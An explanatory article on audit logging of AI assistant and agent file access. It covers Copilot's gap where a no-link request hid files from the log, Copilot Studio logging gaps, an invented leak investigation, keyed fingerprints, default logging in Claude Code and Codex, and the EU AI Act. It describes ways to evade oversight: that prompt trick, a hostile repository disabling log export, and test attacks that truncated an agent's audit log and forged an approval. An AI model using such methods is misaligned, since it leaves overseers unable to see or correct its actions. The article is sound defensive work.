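### How files disappeared from the log

When Copilot summarises a file, the customer's audit log should show which file it opened and for whom. In July 2025 Zack Korman, of the security training company Pistachio, found that if the user asked Copilot not to link to the file in its answer, Copilot still summarised the file but the log didn't list it. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Korman noticed by chance that the log was unreliable while testing a product that used it, so ordinary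 users had probably caused gaps by accident.

Korman described the log as empty. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes a narrower gap, in which Copilot recorded the conversation but not the file's name. An investigator could have seen that an employee used Copilot one afternoon, but not that Copilot had opened the salary list.

The accounts agree on the order of events:

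1. In August 2024 Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity described the fault at the Black Hat security conference, according to heise online's *AI assistant*.
2. Korman found it again on 4 July 2025 and reported it to Microsoft.
3. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft still listed the report as one it was trying to reproduce.
4. On 2 August Microsoft told Korman that the full fix would come on 17 August.
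5. On 14 August Microsoft said it did not plan to inform customers. Korman published the finding on 19 August.

Microsoft rated the fault "important" rather than "critical", so it issued no public vulnerability number. It first explained the decision by saying that customers had nothing to install. Korman objected that customers still needed to know, because some rely on these logs to comply with HIPAA or as evidence in lawsuits. Korman's argument is stronger because a fix to new records doesn't help a company investigating a read from June 2025.

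After the fix, Microsoft 365 for IT Pros asked Copilot to summarise a document without including a link or reference to it, and the new audit record listed the file. One test can't rule out that other prompts still keep a file out of the record.

A second gap appeared within weeks, in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes four kinds of change that the tool did not log. Someone with editing rights could have removed an agent's login requirement, turned off its conversation log, published the new version and questioned it anonymously, without leaving a record of those changes. Microsoft fixed all four by October 2025, but in November two of them again went unlogged in some tests. Datadog still saw the problem in March 2026, and Microsoft said it could not reproduce it.

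### Why an incomplete log cannot clear anyone

A missing log entry is evidence that someone did not read a file only if a read would have produced an entry. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that an employee opened a leaked file, but the log has no entry for that employee. If the log captures 99% of reads, the chance falls to about 0.25%. If it captures 70%, the chance falls only to about 7%.

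Copilot's gap was worse than a random one because users could choose whether the log included the file. An employee who knew the trick and meant to steal the file would have used it, so an empty log would be equally likely whether or not that person was guilty, and the chance of guilt stays at 20%. A colleague who summarised the same file in the ordinary way might appear to be its only reader.

### An invented investigation

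In this invented case, a company's billing service uses a cloud storage key, and developers keep a copy in the project's environment file, `.env`. At 02:14 on Thursday, someone at an unknown internet address uses the key to download invoices. Four agent sessions had run in copies of the project on Monday.

The company keeps four logs. The harness logs prompts and tool calls, the operating system logs each time a process opens `.env`, a network proxy logs connections, and the storage service logs each use of the key. A trusted program on each laptop also adds a fingerprint of the secret to each file entry, so entries about the same secret match.

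| Session | Harness log | Operating-system log | Fingerprint | Connections after the read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, 09:10 | Agent opened `.env` after Ana asked it to fix the storage settings | Harness opened `.env` | Matches the misused key | Model provider |
| Ben, 11:32 | Agent ran `npm install` after Ben asked it to update packages | A script started by that command opened `.env` | Matches the misused key | Model provider, package registry and, within a second, an unfamiliar host |
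| Chloe, 14:05 | A deny rule refused the agent's read of `.env` | Nothing opened `.env` | None | Model provider |
| Dan, 16:20 | Agent opened `.env` after Dan asked about a test | Harness opened `.env` | Different secret | Model provider |

Only Ana's and Ben's sessions read the key. Dan's copy of the file held a test key, and the fingerprint shows this even if Dan has since edited the file. The harness log shows the refusal in Chloe's session, and the operating-system log confirms that her agent did not then get the file another way.

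An investigator can link the session identifiers to Ana and Ben, the users on whose behalf the agent acted. An operating-system log gives only the account name, which is the same whether Ben or the agent started a program. To tell which, the investigator has to trace the script to its parent command and match that command to the agent's session.

An audit trail must record what prompted each read. Ana's request explains the first read. Ben asked only for updated packages, and neither he nor the agent asked for `.env`. A script that came with a package opened it.

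*What left the machine next?* Both sessions contacted the model provider, and Ana's read also sent the key there as part of the conversation. Only Ben's session contacted an unfamiliar host. That connection was encrypted, so the proxy's log doesn't prove that it carried the key.

In the storage service's log, every use of the key before Thursday came from the billing server. The package in Ben's session is therefore the most likely source of the leak, although the key could also have leaked from a backup or a laptop where no agent ran. The company should replace the key and any other secrets in Ben's file before determining the source, and look for the same host in other teams' connection logs.

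With only the harness log, the investigator would have listed Ana and Dan as readers, left Ben out, and started the investigation with the wrong people.

### The fields each entry needs

| Field | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Time, from synchronised clocks | A clock that runs two seconds fast can place the theft before the read |
| User | Nobody can ask the person who started the session |
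| Agent and session | The agent's reads look like the user's own |
| Process and its parent | A read by a script has no link to the command that started it |
| Resolved path | A link named `notes.txt` hides a read of `.env` |
| Outcome, including refusals | An agent that searches for credentials and fails leaves no trace |
| Fingerprint of the secret | Nobody can tell which secret the file held at the time |
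| Instruction or content before the read | A requested read looks the same as a prompt injection |
| Later connections | Nobody knows where to look for copies |

An entry can leave out the instruction itself if it includes an identifier that leads to the text in a separate, better protected store. According to Microsoft, Copilot's records work this way. Each record lists the identifiers of the user's prompt and Copilot's answer, along with the files Copilot opened. For each file, it can also show the sensitivity label, whether access succeeded, which policy blocked it, and whether Copilot detected a prompt injection in it. An investigator could use that last field to start with the sessions in which Copilot read hostile text.

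### How a keyed fingerprint works

A log should not store the secrets themselves. Storing an ordinary hash instead seems to solve this, because the same text always gives the same short code and nobody can run the calculation backwards. *CredLeakBench* compares digests of this kind. Two entries with the same hash almost certainly involve the same secret.

But anyone who obtains the log can hash guesses and compare the results. A password of eight lower-case letters has about 209 billion possibilities, and a computer that tests 10 billion a second would try them all in 21 seconds. Anthropic leaves a hash of a company's Claude Code settings out of exported logs by default because someone could recover a short policy this way. A long random key is safe from guessing, but a log will also cover passwords that people made up.

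A keyed fingerprint adds a second secret, the fingerprint key, to the calculation. The standard method is called HMAC:

fingerprint = HMAC(fingerprint key, secret)

A thief who has the log but not the fingerprint key cannot test guesses against it. The company can still search the log. When it learns that an attacker has a password, an investigator uses the key to compute the password's fingerprint and looks for matching entries.

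The agent must not be able to read the fingerprint key, so the program that computes fingerprints should run under a separate account. All laptops need the same key for their entries to match, so a thief who extracts it from one laptop can attack the whole company's log. The company can limit the damage by changing the key regularly and keeping old keys locked away for searches of older records.

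The program should fingerprint each value in a file separately, because a fingerprint of the whole file would change if someone edited any line. Some credentials, such as AWS access keys, have a public identifier that a log can store instead of a fingerprint.

### Four places to record

| Recording point | What it records well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The user's request, the session, each tool call and each refusal | Files that scripts open |
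| Operating system | Every opening of a watched file, by any program | The reason for the read, and secrets that arrive through environment variables or printed output |
| Network proxy | The host, the program and whether the policy allowed the connection | Encrypted contents, traffic that avoids the proxy, and use of the key on another computer |
| Service that accepts the credential | Every use of the key, including a thief's | How the key leaked, and whether the user or the agent used it |

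The last gap is the missing attribution that *Agent Authenticator* lists as a failure class. A service's log can have other gaps. By default, AWS does not log downloads of individual stored files, so in the invented case an AWS customer might have learned that a stranger used the key but not which invoices they took.

A company that can afford only two of these logs should probably start with the harness's and the service's. The harness's log connects reads to people and requests, and the service's log is the only one that records reads from a thief's computer. Those two logs would have missed the package script in Ben's session, so a company whose agents install outside packages also needs the operating system's log.

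Product descriptions can make logging sound more complete than it is. NVIDIA's *Which AI agent sandbox logs every file access and network call* (2026) recommends the company's own OpenShell, which records the host, port, program and decision for every attempted connection. For files, it describes only a block on access outside permitted folders, not a log of the reads that OpenShell allows.

### What the tools record by default

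| Tool | Default record of file reads | How to get more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Plain-text transcript on the user's disk | Turn on the export to a central log, then a separate setting for file paths and commands |
| Codex | Session transcript on the user's disk | Turn on the export |
| Linux | None | Add an audit rule for each file or folder to watch |
| Windows | None in the security log | Turn on file auditing, then mark the files or folders to watch |
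| macOS | None that lasts | Install a monitoring program, since Apple disabled the older audit system in macOS 14 |

On a typical laptop, then, the only record of an agent's reads is a file that the agent's own user can delete.

Claude Code's export includes much of what the hypothetical investigation needed. Every event has a session identifier, and events that follow the same prompt share a prompt identifier, so an investigator can collect everything one request caused. If the user signed in with a Claude account, each event also includes their email address. Companies that connect through an API key or a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock get only an installation identifier and must add the user's name themselves.

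Records of refusals are less complete. The export includes an event for each rejected tool call, but Anthropic lists file paths only for calls that ran. A refused read would therefore appear as a rejected use of the Read tool, without the file's name. The event also doesn't show which rule refused the call. A company can record the path with a hook, its own script that Claude Code runs before each tool call, and match that record to the event by the call's identifier.

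The setting that adds file paths also adds full shell commands, and some commands contain passwords. Turning it on can copy those secrets into the central log, where more people can read them. Codex has a similar problem because its export includes snippets of tool output. OpenAI advises companies to treat tool arguments and outputs as sensitive and, where possible, to remove secrets before storing them. Codex also can't send its export to the company's log server when it runs with network access turned off, so a strict sandbox needs an exception for that one host.

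Claude Code and Codex differ in how much control a project has over the log. In Claude Code, a repository's settings file can't turn on the log export or redirect it, but it can turn the export off unless the company's managed settings, or the environment in which Claude Code starts, set that value. A hostile repository could therefore turn off the export before its instructions take effect, so companies that use Claude Code should set the value in managed settings. Codex ignores telemetry settings in a project's file, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*.

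### Keeping the agent away from its own log

An agent that runs under the user's account can change any file the user can change, including the log. In one of Commey's test configurations, where the agent's process ran outside a sandbox, scripted attacks truncated the audit log and edited the approval store to make the agent's own commit appear approved.

The simplest way to protect the records is to send each one immediately to another machine, using a credential that can add records but not read or delete them. Anthropic warns against putting even that credential in a cloud environment's variables, because everyone who uses the environment can read them. Some cloud storage services also offer write-once retention, which prevents anyone, including administrators, from deleting a record before a set date.

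A hash chain reveals changes by storing in each record the hash of the one before it. If someone edits record 600, its hash no longer matches the copy in record 601, and a program that checks the chain will find the mismatch. An attacker who can write records could still avoid detection by recomputing every later hash, and one who deletes only the newest records leaves a shorter chain with no mismatches.

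Commey's broker addresses both. It signs each record with a key that the agent doesn't have, which prevents rebuilding, and gives the agent a receipt containing the record's hash. Anyone who keeps a later receipt can prove that records are missing from the end. The broker writes one record before each permitted action and another afterwards, so a crash in between leaves evidence that something began.

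*Agent Authenticator* proposes sending a signed signal at regular intervals, so that an administrator who stops the log leaves a visible gap. It calls such measures tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, because they reveal interference by an administrator but can't prevent it. It also labels records of purely local actions, such as file edits, as harness-reported, because no independent program confirmed them.

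Even if Microsoft had signed and chained every Copilot record, the file names would still have been missing, because a chain protects only what a program writes down. Testers can find such gaps by deliberately triggering file reads and checking that the entries appear. If a fault drops 10% of entries at random, 20 test reads have a 12% chance of missing it, and 44 have about a 1% chance.

Random tests won't find a gap that depends on how the agent reads a file. The tests should have the agent read files through the built-in tool, `cat`, a Python script, and a link with another name, and should include a request that the agent not mention the file. They should be repeated after every update, since Datadog found that Microsoft's log entries became unreliable again after a repair.

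### How long to keep records, and who may read them

Willison (2025), a software developer, called Claude Code's deletion of transcripts after 30 days "a nasty default behavior" and recommended a setting that delays it for 274 years. Keeping transcripts longer helps people who want to reuse old sessions, but it also prolongs the exposure of the secrets in them.

Separating the entries from the content avoids most of this conflict. An entry with the fields above might take 500 bytes, so a company whose agents read a million files a week would store about 26 gigabytes a year, which costs very little. It could keep these entries for two years and the prompts and outputs for 30 days, and preserve the content of relevant sessions as soon as an investigation starts. Investigations that start after 30 days would lack some of the content. If the invented theft had been discovered after six weeks,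 Ben's exact request would have been gone, but the entries would still have shown that his session read the key, so the company would have known which credentials to replace.

Prompts can be as private as the files, because employees ask AI assistants about illnesses, disputes and job applications. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* warns that putting such content in a general audit log would be a major privacy violation, and that an attacker who took over an administrator's account could harvest it.

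Microsoft handles this by restricting access to the text separately. Bertram (2026) explains in *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer* that an administrator may see the user, time and files but no prompt, either because Microsoft's compliance system did not capture it or because the administrator lacks permission to read it. An investigator should find out which applies before an incident, since only missing permission is easy to fix afterwards.

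An audit trail also needs to record who reads the logs. *New Audit Events Capture User Access to Purview Solutions* (Redmond, 2026) describes two new events that record who opens Microsoft's compliance tools. Detailed records also carry legal risk. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros cites the law firm Redgrave's concern that a log showing which files an assistant opened could lead the other side in a lawsuit to demand those files, even if the assistant opened them only briefly.

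### The EU AI Act's logging rules

The EU AI Act requires logging only for high-risk systems. These include AI used for purposes listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI built into certain regulated products. The requirement normally doesn't cover a coding agent that does ordinary programming, but it probably covers an agent that screens job applications.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risky situations and monitor the system's performance in use. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organisation using the system to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Claude Code's 30-day default would be too short for such a system, and the 180 days for which Microsoft keeps audit records of other companies'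 AI applications would fall a few days short.

The 2024 text applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on those dates in May 2026. A company should check the final text before relying on the later dates.

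The Act specifies log fields only for some systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical traits. For other high-risk systems, it sets the purposes of logging and leaves the details to the provider, so a log could meet the six-month rule without showing which files an agent opened.
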